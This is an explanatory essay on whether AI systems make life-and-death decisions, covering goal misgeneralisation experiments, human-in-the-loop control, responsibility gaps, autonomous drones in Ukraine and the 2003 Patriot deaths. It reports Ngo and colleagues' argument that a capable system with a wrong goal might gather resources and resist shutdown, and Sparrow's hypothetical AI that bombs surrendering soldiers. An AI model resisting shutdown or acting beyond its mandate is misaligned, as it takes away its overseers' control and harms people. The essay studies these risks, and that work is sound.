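# Whether AI Systems Make Life-and-Death Decisions, and When Misgeneralised Goals Become Dangerous

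## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose targets to armed forces, steer some cars and help doctors read scans. Public debate about how dangerous this is tends to conflate two claims that depend on different evidence. One is that AI already makes life-and-death decisions, meaning choices among options that differ in who is killed, left to die or saved. The other is that an AI system with a wrongly learned goal would be dangerous.

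The claim that AI systems make life-and-death decisions comes mostly from people who work on weapons and the laws of war. *Killer robots*, by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, says that autonomous weapons "make life-and-death decisions through algorithms". *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for a ban on such weapons aimed at people. The claim that misgeneralised goals can become dangerous comes from research on how machines learn. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that future systems trained like today's could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and that using these systems might irreversibly undermine human control over the world.

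Press coverage in September 2026 mixed the two subjects. Arab News, in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, moves within a few paragraphs from a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI models to the targeting software that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Jacobin, in *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contrasts the two and says that talk of future doomsday makes it easy to forget that AI "is already killing people".

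### Why the claims are separate

Two hypothetical towns each have one ambulance station. In Hilltown, an AI system dispatches the ambulances on its own. When two calls come in and only one ambulance is free, the system chooses which caller gets it, and no person reviews the choice. The system has learned exactly the goal its operators intended, which is to reach the sickest caller first. It therefore makes life-and-death decisions without having a misgeneralised goal.

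In Rivertown a human dispatcher handles every call. A similar program is being tested on a spare computer and cannot send anything. Its training calls come from years when a nursing home stood beside the station and the sickest callers were always the closest, so the program learned to favour short drives. No AI system in Rivertown makes life-and-death decisions, but this program would be dangerous if the town gave it the dispatcher's job, especially once the nursing home had moved across the river.

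On the first day of the United States' war with Iran, an American strike destroyed a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children, according to Arab News. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model used in the targeting worked from out-of-date information and had no hidden objective. The post assumes a model was involved. Arab News reported in September that the US had not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike, though the commander of the campaign had confirmed the use of AI tools to process data. If the post is right about the cause, software contributed to a mass killing without having a wrong goal, and checking the age of the imagery would have done more good than any change to the model's learned goals.

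### What training settles and what it leaves open

A modern AI system starts as a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure changes the parameters until the program scores well on some task, so engineers do not write out the system's behaviour rule by rule.

The score can come from examples. The program labels a photograph of a skin mark "harmless" or "cancer", and the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer to a doctor's label. The score can also come from rewards, as in reinforcement learning. The program earns points when its actions turn out well, and the procedure makes the actions that led to points more likely. Ngo and colleagues describe a two-stage recipe for training large language models. The model first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data, typically by predicting the next piece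 of a text, and then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards that reflect human judgments of its output.

Deployment is the use of the system for real work. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that learning stops when deployment begins. Some systems keep learning while in use, so their training and deployment are not clearly separate.

Situations in deployment rarely match those in training exactly, and researchers call the difference distribution shift. For example, a camera system that learned on dry roads meets snow, or Rivertown's nursing home moves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains in general terms why this matters even when training went perfectly. Training searches through a family of functions that turn inputs into outputs. Each setting θ of the parameters picks out one function, f_θ, and training chooses a setting by its score on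 the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well, but their functions give different outputs in situations that come up later. The training score cannot distinguish between them, so which one the engineers get depends on the built-in tendencies of that kind of model and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

"Sickest first" and "shortest drive first" are such a pair. As long as the nursing home is next to the station, both rules send the ambulance to the same place and get the same score, so another million calls of the same kind would not reveal a difference between them.

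Shah and colleagues also built small demonstrations. In one, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) played a game on a grid. It earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster ran into it. Shields earned nothing, but a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. The team trained one agent on rounds of 25 steps and tested it on rounds of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields made sense. Later in a long round, the agent had often destroyed every monster, which made shields worthless. It still collected them skilfully, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps.

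Two details of this experiment also apply to larger systems. The agent caused the distribution shift itself by winning, and the scoring was correct throughout, since no shield ever earned a point. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. "Goal" here means only what the system's behaviour consistently brings about. The definition used by Shah and colleagues doesn't require the system to have an inner desire.

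The remedy was simple in this case because the researchers knew which situation was missing from training. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps had met stretches without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. A toy game does not show how often the problem arises in systems that people rely on.

In war, nobody can be sure of knowing what the training data is missing. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, addresses the objection that combat is too novel and variable for any dataset to represent, which is a worry about distribution shift. It also argues that if the cues a soldier relies on, such as how and when a suspicious van moves, are systematic enough to guide human judgment, engineers can in principle build them into a model. That may be so, but a model can still fail to learn from the information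 it is given. In the grid game, the 25-step agent's training contained what it needed to tell apples from shields, yet it learned the wrong goal.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Whether a failure like this affects anyone depends partly on the people around the system. Officials and scholars describe those people's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out.

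- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. A phone drafts a reply to a message, and nothing goes out until the owner presses "send".
- With a human on the loop, a person can watch the system and stop it. Cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver keeps an eye on the road and can brake at any moment.
- With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither once the system is running. An airbag inflates within a fraction of a second of a crash, too fast for anyone in the car to approve or prevent it.

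The US military applies the same scheme to weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the definitions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It has a human on the loop if operators can monitor it and halt an attack. It has a human out of the loop if, once activated, it selects and engages targets with no further intervention. These definitions depend mainly on what the operator does, and much less on how advanced the technology is.

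The in-the-loop category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has picked. After launch, a person may no longer be in the loop. Saying that a weapon "has a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which decision the human is in the loop for.

The label is not always a fixed property of the machine. DiNapoli (2026), in the law-journal article *The End of the Loop*, cites the legal scholar Brian Cox's description of one system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". A buyer or treaty inspector could not tell from the hardware which mode the operator would choose.

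Being on the loop is the least stable of these positions. Human Rights Watch (2013), in an early paper on US policy, classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to count. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* lists reasons why supervision fails: people grow bored watching a machine that mostly works, the machine may act too fast for anyone to challenge it, and network delays make this worse when the supervisor is far away. A driver using cruise control usually has seconds to brake, but if that time were short enough, the driver would be as unable to intervene as with an airbag.

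### Decision support and delegation

In decision support, a system ranks, scores or recommends, and a person formally decides. In delegation, people give a system the authority to make a decision that a person would otherwise make.

The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), for example, describes a program that scores loan applicants for credit. A credit officer uses the score as one basis for a decision and also looks at what it may have missed, such as a sound business whose young owner has little credit history. If the program could refuse applicants with no officer involved, the bank would have delegated the decision to it, even if the program and its scores stayed the same.

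The difference can be enormous when the stakes are higher. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Arab News, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and he refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. Oko had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If the Soviet command had relied on Oko to confirm attacks, the false alarm would have been passed up the chain of command as a real one. Petrov said much later that nobody would have objected if he had passed it on, so the safeguard depended as much on his willingness to doubt the machine as on his formal role.

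The distinction is less clear when an officer approves everything a system recommends, because the officer then has formal authority but adds nothing to the decision. *Israel's Use of AI in War*, from CASMI, a centre for machine-intelligence safety at Northwestern University, asks whether engineers are building systems that people will by their nature use without question, whether or not they are accurate. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to have its language models used for fully autonomous weapons. She writes that the refusal may be ethically valuable but seems to suggest that the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard.

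### Two questions and the answers on offer

Who makes life-and-death decisions today, and what does "decide" mean here? Kenneth Roth writes in *AI weapons systems are already here* that in Gaza "an algorithm has been deciding who lives and who dies". In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. According to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the two organisations had not confirmed that such weapons had been used on the battlefield. By November, Common Dreams was describing them as already in use in *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, which attributed three civilian deaths in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia to a Russian drone of this kind.

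Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, says that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also says that human judgment remains central to targeting. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's journal, predicts that people who must keep pace with machines in future wars will have at best an illusion of control.

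The other question is under what conditions a wrong goal leads to deaths. For Rivertown's program to kill someone, the town would have to give it the dispatcher's job, the nursing home would have to move, the program would have to keep working smoothly after the move, and the error would have to go unnoticed until it was too late. People disagree about which of these conditions matter most and whether all of them are needed.

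Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* emphasises the role a system is given, attributing the harm in Gaza to fairly unsophisticated targeting software that an army chose to use rather than to advanced systems that escape control. Ngo and colleagues emphasise capability, since a sufficiently capable system with a wrong goal might gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its original job. Shah and colleagues emphasise the difference between training and use, because of which even correct feedback can produce a capable system with the wrong goal. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* proposes that policymakers stop using talk of machine intentions as a guide, and that error rates be published for every component of a targeting system, tested under the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

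## What it means for a machine to make a decision

People who disagree about whether machines decide who dies often agree on what the machine did but disagree about what counts as deciding. Much of the dispute comes from using the word in three different senses.

A system decides *in effect* when its output settles the outcome and nobody has all the time, information and authority needed to change it. A car passenger has no time to stop an airbag. A nurse in a clinic without a cancer specialist has time to question a program's diagnosis but may lack the knowledge. A clerk may see that a program has wrongly refused an applicant but have no authority to reverse the refusal. Hilltown's ambulance program decides in effect because nobody reviews its output.

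A person decides *with understanding* when they weigh reasons for and against the options and grasp what is at stake. A surgeon choosing which of two patients to operate on first, for example, knows that the other may die waiting and what that death would mean.

A person decides *answerably* when others can rightly hold them to account for the choice. Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that holding someone to account means expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or finding it fitting to respond to them with resentment, gratitude, blame or praise.

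When an adult makes a considered choice, all three senses usually apply at once, so one word is enough in everyday speech. But even with people, some senses can apply without the others. A toddler who fires a loaded gun determines what happens without understanding it, and would not be held responsible. A minister who signs a stack of orders without reading them is responsible for them, despite not having weighed anything.

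### Five devices

The table applies the three senses to five devices. The homing missile follows the heat of an aircraft that a pilot chose. The image classifier, a program that labels pictures, scores each object in view of a weapon's camera, and the weapon attacks the first object whose score for "tank" passes a threshold. The language model receives three plans for evacuating a town and picks one.

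| Device | In effect | With understanding | Answerably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes: it settles who dies and when | No | No |
| Airbag | Yes: it settles whether and when to inflate | No | No |
| Homing missile | Mostly the route, since a person chose the target | No | No |
| Image classifier that picks a target | Yes, if the weapon fires without review | No | No |
| Language model that picks a plan | Yes, if people or software carry out the plan without review | Disputed | No |

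A landmine determines who dies, though most people would balk at saying that it decides anything. A missile is far more sophisticated but determines little beyond its own path. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) writes in *Killer Robots* that when armies use anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed.

It sounds more natural to say that the classifier chose its target than that the mine did, probably because the classifier sorts among many objects and a small change in the picture could have led it to select a different one. Still, the two mechanisms are similar, since both set off an explosive when a number passes a threshold. Anyone who thinks the classifier decides and the mine doesn't has to say how much sorting is enough to count as deciding.

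An airbag can kill, for instance by inflating against a small child in the front seat, so its controller sometimes determines whether someone lives or dies. Few people mind this. Passengers and designers want the same thing, and hardly anyone would prefer to have a person judge each crash. Some of the unease about machines making decisions may therefore come from what people use them for.

People's intuitions differ most about the language model, because it can write the kind of sentence a person would give as a reason, such as "Take the northern road, since the southern bridge may not hold." One test is to change the fact about the bridge; if the model then picks a different plan, that fact affected its choice. The test doesn't show whether the model understands what a collapse would mean for the people on the bridge.

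### The argument that machines only carry out human decisions

A common view is that no machine decides anything, and that saying otherwise lets people avoid responsibility. The essay *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* warns that the language of the campaign against autonomous weapons risks assigning moral responsibility to sophisticated tools.

1. Deciding requires understanding what is at stake.
2. Machines do not understand what is at stake.
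3. So machines do not decide.
4. When a weapon kills someone, somebody decided that this person would die.
5. The people who activated the weapon are the only candidates left.
6. So whoever activated the weapon decided.

Step 2 has the most support. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. However, *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) cautions that claims about what AI can never do in principle tend to turn out false.

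An objection to step 1 starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and asking what it would be reasonable for it to do. On his view, attributing goals this way is justified when it predicts behaviour well. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, but it is far quicker to assume that the program wants the opponent's queen and knows how the pieces move.

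Dung (2023) applies this view to AI systems in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*. A system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps to predict, understand or control what it does. This is typically true of a system that seeks a certain state in many different situations and maintains it despite disturbances. By this standard, chess programs have goals, and so do sufficiently complex language models, whose behaviour is easier to predict if we attribute to them the goal of completing text accurately. Dung adds that these goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, so they do not exist only in an observer's interpretation.

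Applying the test to the five devices shows that the homing missile has a goal in Dung's sense, even though a person chose its target, and that the landmine has none, even though it determines who dies. The table would not suggest this result. Saying that the missile is trying to reach an aircraft helps us predict that it will turn when the aircraft turns and correct its course after a gust of wind. If we already know how much pressure sets off the landmine, saying that it "wants" to kill adds nothing.

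The objection only partly succeeds. It answers those who argue that machines don't make decisions because they have no aims. But Dung calls his notion of a goal minimal, and a program can aim at a queen without understanding what anything is worth to anyone. A defender of step 1 can accept everything Dung writes about goals and still insist that deciding requires more than having a goal.

Step 4 is weaker, and people who make the argument often leave it unstated. Suppose a ship's captain has one lifeboat seat left for two passengers, Anna and Ben, and tosses a coin for it. Anna gets the seat and Ben drowns. The captain decided to use the coin, and deserves the blame if that was a bad way to choose, but did not decide that Ben would drown. Similarly, someone who activates a weapon that picks its own targets decides that it will attack something, but not whom it will kill.

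Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the same conclusion. Commanders who send children into battle do not control what the children do, and the children do not understand enough to be responsible for it. If a child soldier shoots a villager, the child's lack of understanding doesn't mean that the commander chose the villager. The comparison is imperfect because, as Sparrow notes, children are much more autonomous than any robot that existed when he wrote.

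### Who answers for what the machine does

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, and responsibility passes with it. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because a user could not expect that.

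When a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer when it sees similar ground again. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience from Mars that wasn't in the original program. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the vehicle to be responsible for the loss, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

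Matthias's case is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. If learning stops before deployment, the maker can test the exact version that customers will run. But Matthias also makes an argument that applies to these machines. He writes that what a neural network has learned can't be looked up in a list of rules, so testers can only try inputs and watch the outputs. Thorough testing tells the maker a good deal about the machine, but it can still miss the input that matters.

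Sparrow applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who should face that charge when an AI does it.

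- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous machine can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does who orders long-range artillery fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison works while "autonomous" only means "unpredictable". Once the machine is really choosing its own targets, the officer would be answering for something outside their control.
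- Punishing the machine would require that it could suffer, in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this line of thought the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this accountability as the least soldiers owe their enemies. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

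Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap covers fewer weapons than its fame suggests. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The gap exists only for machines that are too independent for their actions to be attributed to the officer and too unlike people to be blamed themselves. A weapon that runs an image classifier does not clearly belong in that group. If an officer releases one beside a busy road and it hits a bus, calling the officer reckless makes as much sense as it would if the weapon were a shell.

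Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This eases the worry that holding an officer responsible would be unfair, since the person volunteered. It is less obvious that volunteering makes someone blameworthy for a killing they could not have foreseen.

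Skerker and colleagues report that two of them have also argued that Sparrow's objection loses its force if the weapons never make mistakes, because there would be no wrongful death for anyone to answer for. Sparrow developed a different objection in *Robots and respect* (2016) and related work. Skerker and colleagues summarise him as holding that just killing requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target legitimate to attack. He argues that when a robot picks the target, in a fundamental sense no one decides whether that person should live.

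This contradicts step 4 of the argument that machines only carry out human decisions, since on Sparrow's account nobody made the decision. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could break the link between the person who launches it and the person it kills unless the machine were a full moral agent, in which case it could take the blame. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

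### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that would not also apply to driverless cars. They offered two, both about whether a machine can decide with understanding.

One argument that machines can't exercise moral judgment is that they can only follow rules, and nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. However carefully someone writes the list, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning may avoid this problem, because the machine works out its own principles from a large set of sample cases. This reply is stronger now that engineers build most AI systems that way, but it doesn't show that a machine that has learned to match human verdicts understands them.

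The other objection would apply even to a weapon that always attacked the right targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who might kill only legitimate targets but cannot appreciate the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. In just war theory, a tradition going back to Augustine, soldiers should fight with the right intentions. On the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness, so a machine without beliefs and desires cannot act for the right reasons. The three philosophers consider this a serious reason against such weapons, but think other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

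Philosophical Disquisitions uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between moral judgment and accuracy. A soldier with sound moral judgment selects a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a weapon with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier means fifteen more attacks on inappropriate targets. Someone who still prefers the soldier has to explain to the victims why his moral judgment justified those additional attacks.

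Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Because soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge, *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for a wrong reason are preferable to regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument and that of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser both rest on an incoherent assumption, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

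Skerker and colleagues look for what is sound in the common revulsion at autonomous weapons. On their account, soldiers on opposing sides have in effect agreed to give up their right not to be attacked, but only to others who can reason morally and understand the value of a life. An officer cannot pass the resulting permission to attack on to a machine that could never have held it, so an army that uses such a machine breaks the agreement even if every target is lawful. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether what soldiers owe each other should outweigh the lives that such a weapon might save.

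### How much the person leaves open

A machine can decide, in effect, to a greater or lesser degree, because the person who activates it fixes some things and leaves others open. Military writers often divide an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that in much modern military technology machines already handle every step except the decision about whom to target. That decision has several parts, since someone or something must settle the kind of target, the place, the time and the individual.

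Suppose an officer watches a truck for an hour and then launches a missile at it. She chooses the truck, and the missile determines its own path and, by hitting or missing, whether the attack succeeds. If she cannot see who is inside, her choice still leaves open who will be attacked.

Now suppose the officer launches a weapon that will attack any vehicle it finds in an area of ten square kilometres over the next two hours. If 40 vehicles are there at launch and 60 more drive through in that time, the weapon determines which of the 100 it destroys. She has never seen most of them. A truck that was carrying shells at launch may be carrying a family an hour later, and some of the drivers had not yet left home when she made her last choice.

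There is no point between these two launches at which the machine starts to decide. The officer could cut the two hours to five minutes, restrict the weapon to tanks, or pick a stretch of desert where she knows only one vehicle is moving. Each limit gives part of the choice back to her, and the last makes the second launch almost the same as the first. What campaigners call meaningful human control depends partly on limits like these.

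Two decades ago, weapons makers were working towards weapons that could be launched without a person choosing the target. Sparrow described a planned US Air Force munition that would search an area of 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres), identify targets in it and choose among three warhead settings. An officer who launched it would leave both the target and the form of the attack for the munition to select. How much the Russian drone in the reported Zaporizhzhia strike decided also depends on what its crew had left open.

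In one respect, a landmine leaves even more undecided than the munition does. The soldier who buries it chooses only the place, and it may kill someone who was not yet born at the time. An airbag's designers don't know when it will deploy, but there is little doubt about whom it will act on, since that is whoever is sitting in that seat. How much is left for a machine to determine therefore has little to do with how advanced it is.

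The number of possible targets does not determine how much is at stake in a weapon's choice. When a weapon selects one of a hundred enemy tanks in an empty desert, which one it hits may hardly matter morally. The choice is far more serious when there are only two vehicles and one is an ambulance.

Instructions in words also leave some decisions to the machine, and broader instructions leave more. If someone tells a language model to send the patients out by the northern road, the model still has to decide when they leave. If the instruction is only to get the patients to safety, the model also has to choose the route, the order in which they leave and perhaps who stays behind. A model that has learned a wrong goal, such as emptying beds quickly, can do far more harm under the broader instruction.

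## Weapons that select their own targets

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have tested drones that let software make the final choice of target. These are autonomous weapon systems, with no human involvement after launch. The hardware can be cheap. The Molniya, a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane, is made of plywood and foam, costs about 300 dollars in its basic form and flies up to 30 kilometres, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*.

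### How target selection works

Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describe recent Russian drones that work roughly like this:

1. People choose an area and load a route into the drone as a series of waypoints. They also load photographs of the ground and a vision model, a program that has learned from thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person".
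2. The drone flies the route without a pilot. Its computer compares the live camera picture with the stored photographs to work out where it is, so it can rely less on satellite navigation.
3. Near the end of the route, the model starts to search. It marks regions of each picture and gives them scores, for example 0.9 for "propane tank".
4. When a score passes a threshold, the software treats that object as the target and steers to keep it in the middle of the picture until the drone hits it.

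The scores and the threshold are standard in object-recognition software, though the Russian version may differ in detail. Whoever sets the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. At 0.5 the drone will attack more things that only look like propane tanks, and at 0.95 it will more often fly past real ones.

Many drones use software only for the "last mile", after a pilot has selected the target. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* describes a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, sent to hit a Russian drone team sheltering in abandoned warehouses near the border. Russian jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, made by a company that former Google chief Eric Schmidt runs. Once he had a target, he pressed a button and the software took over. The drone lost contact with him on the way but still hit the target.

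Like a drone that finds its own target, Lipa's drone had no link to a person in its last seconds. But Lipa had already chosen the target, and the software only had to track it. When software selects the target, the drone can attack an object that nobody has looked at. Nobody gets to reject the choice either, as a person can when software such as Israel's Lavender or the American Maven proposes a target for approval.

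It is sometimes unclear whether a person or the weapon selected the target. The Ukrainian company X-Drone makes software that lets drones look for a fixed target, such as an oil tank, and strike it without a pilot. If there is only one oil tank where the drone starts looking, the person who chose the place has in practice chosen the tank.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone swooped towards a filling station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, tried to run but was killed. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their wounds, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. Russian forces had been attacking filling stations in the city since that morning, the regional governor said in IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у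 Запоріжжі, є жертви*.

Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for The New York Times, that no pilot had guided the drone. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that operators had programmed it to fly to a particular filling station. Once close, it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects.

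The physical evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out point by point, has several layers, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

- The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. But pilots also steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, and others simply fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so a missing antenna does not show that software picked the target.
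- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which sell for a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, calls the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. A computer like this could also serve for navigation alone.
- The module was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images on it and code that revealed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. This is the only evidence that bears directly on target selection.

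Nearly all of this comes from one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but photographs cannot show what software was running. They were taken of two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, Russia's defence ministry had not commented when a Ukrainian adviser first described the autonomous Molniya in early July. That earlier drone also seems to have used different electronics, since Mediafax says its computer was a FlyCore board, so Russia may have been testing more than one version.

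Still, the Ukrainian account is plausible, because it fits the hardware and what Ukraine's own companies are building. But Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons, so an independent reading of the code would be valuable.

### What the software chose and what it did not

If the Ukrainian account is right, the operators chose the city, the filling station, the time of day and the kind of object to hit. They also chose to send a drone that nobody could call back. According to local air defence officials, Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Attacking a city filling station in daytime put bystanders at risk however the drone was guided, and one with fixed coordinates could have killed the same people. Ukrainian police opened a war crimes case over that day's attacks.

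That left the software to choose which tank to hit and how to approach it. In the terms used earlier, the software would in effect have decided which tank exploded, but the drone never reached one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. On the day of the attack, prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* quoted the governor as saying that the drone struck the station's grounds, so the exact point of impact is uncertain.

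According to the later account, the blast happened where it did because of a crash, and no person or program had picked out Bubynets, Svirin or Karpii. The claim that a machine chose to kill them is therefore wrong, even if everything the investigators found is correct.

Although the drone crashed, its lack of a pilot may have mattered more to these three deaths than its ability to select a target. A pilot watching through the camera might have steered round the building, or seen people running and turned away. A pilot might also have hit the tanks, and an explosion there could have killed many more people. Nobody can know which would have happened.

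Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia is believed to have inflicted "without a human in the loop". That description fits the last part of the flight but not the choice of filling station. Bondar claims more narrowly that this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In an analysis that Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* cites, she also cautions that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

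### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Long before these drones, software had contributed to deaths by misidentifying targets. The Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots them down. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, counts it among the first American tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked a third friendly jet, which bombed a radar in response.

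The Tornado case is better documented. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

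So the machine mislabelled the target, and a person fired. The AI Incident Database, which carries The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), likewise describes the American pilot's death in its entry title as a killing "Upon Approval to Fire". The Patriot deaths are good evidence that people giving approval under time pressure may not catch a machine's mistake, but weak evidence about weapons that act without human approval.

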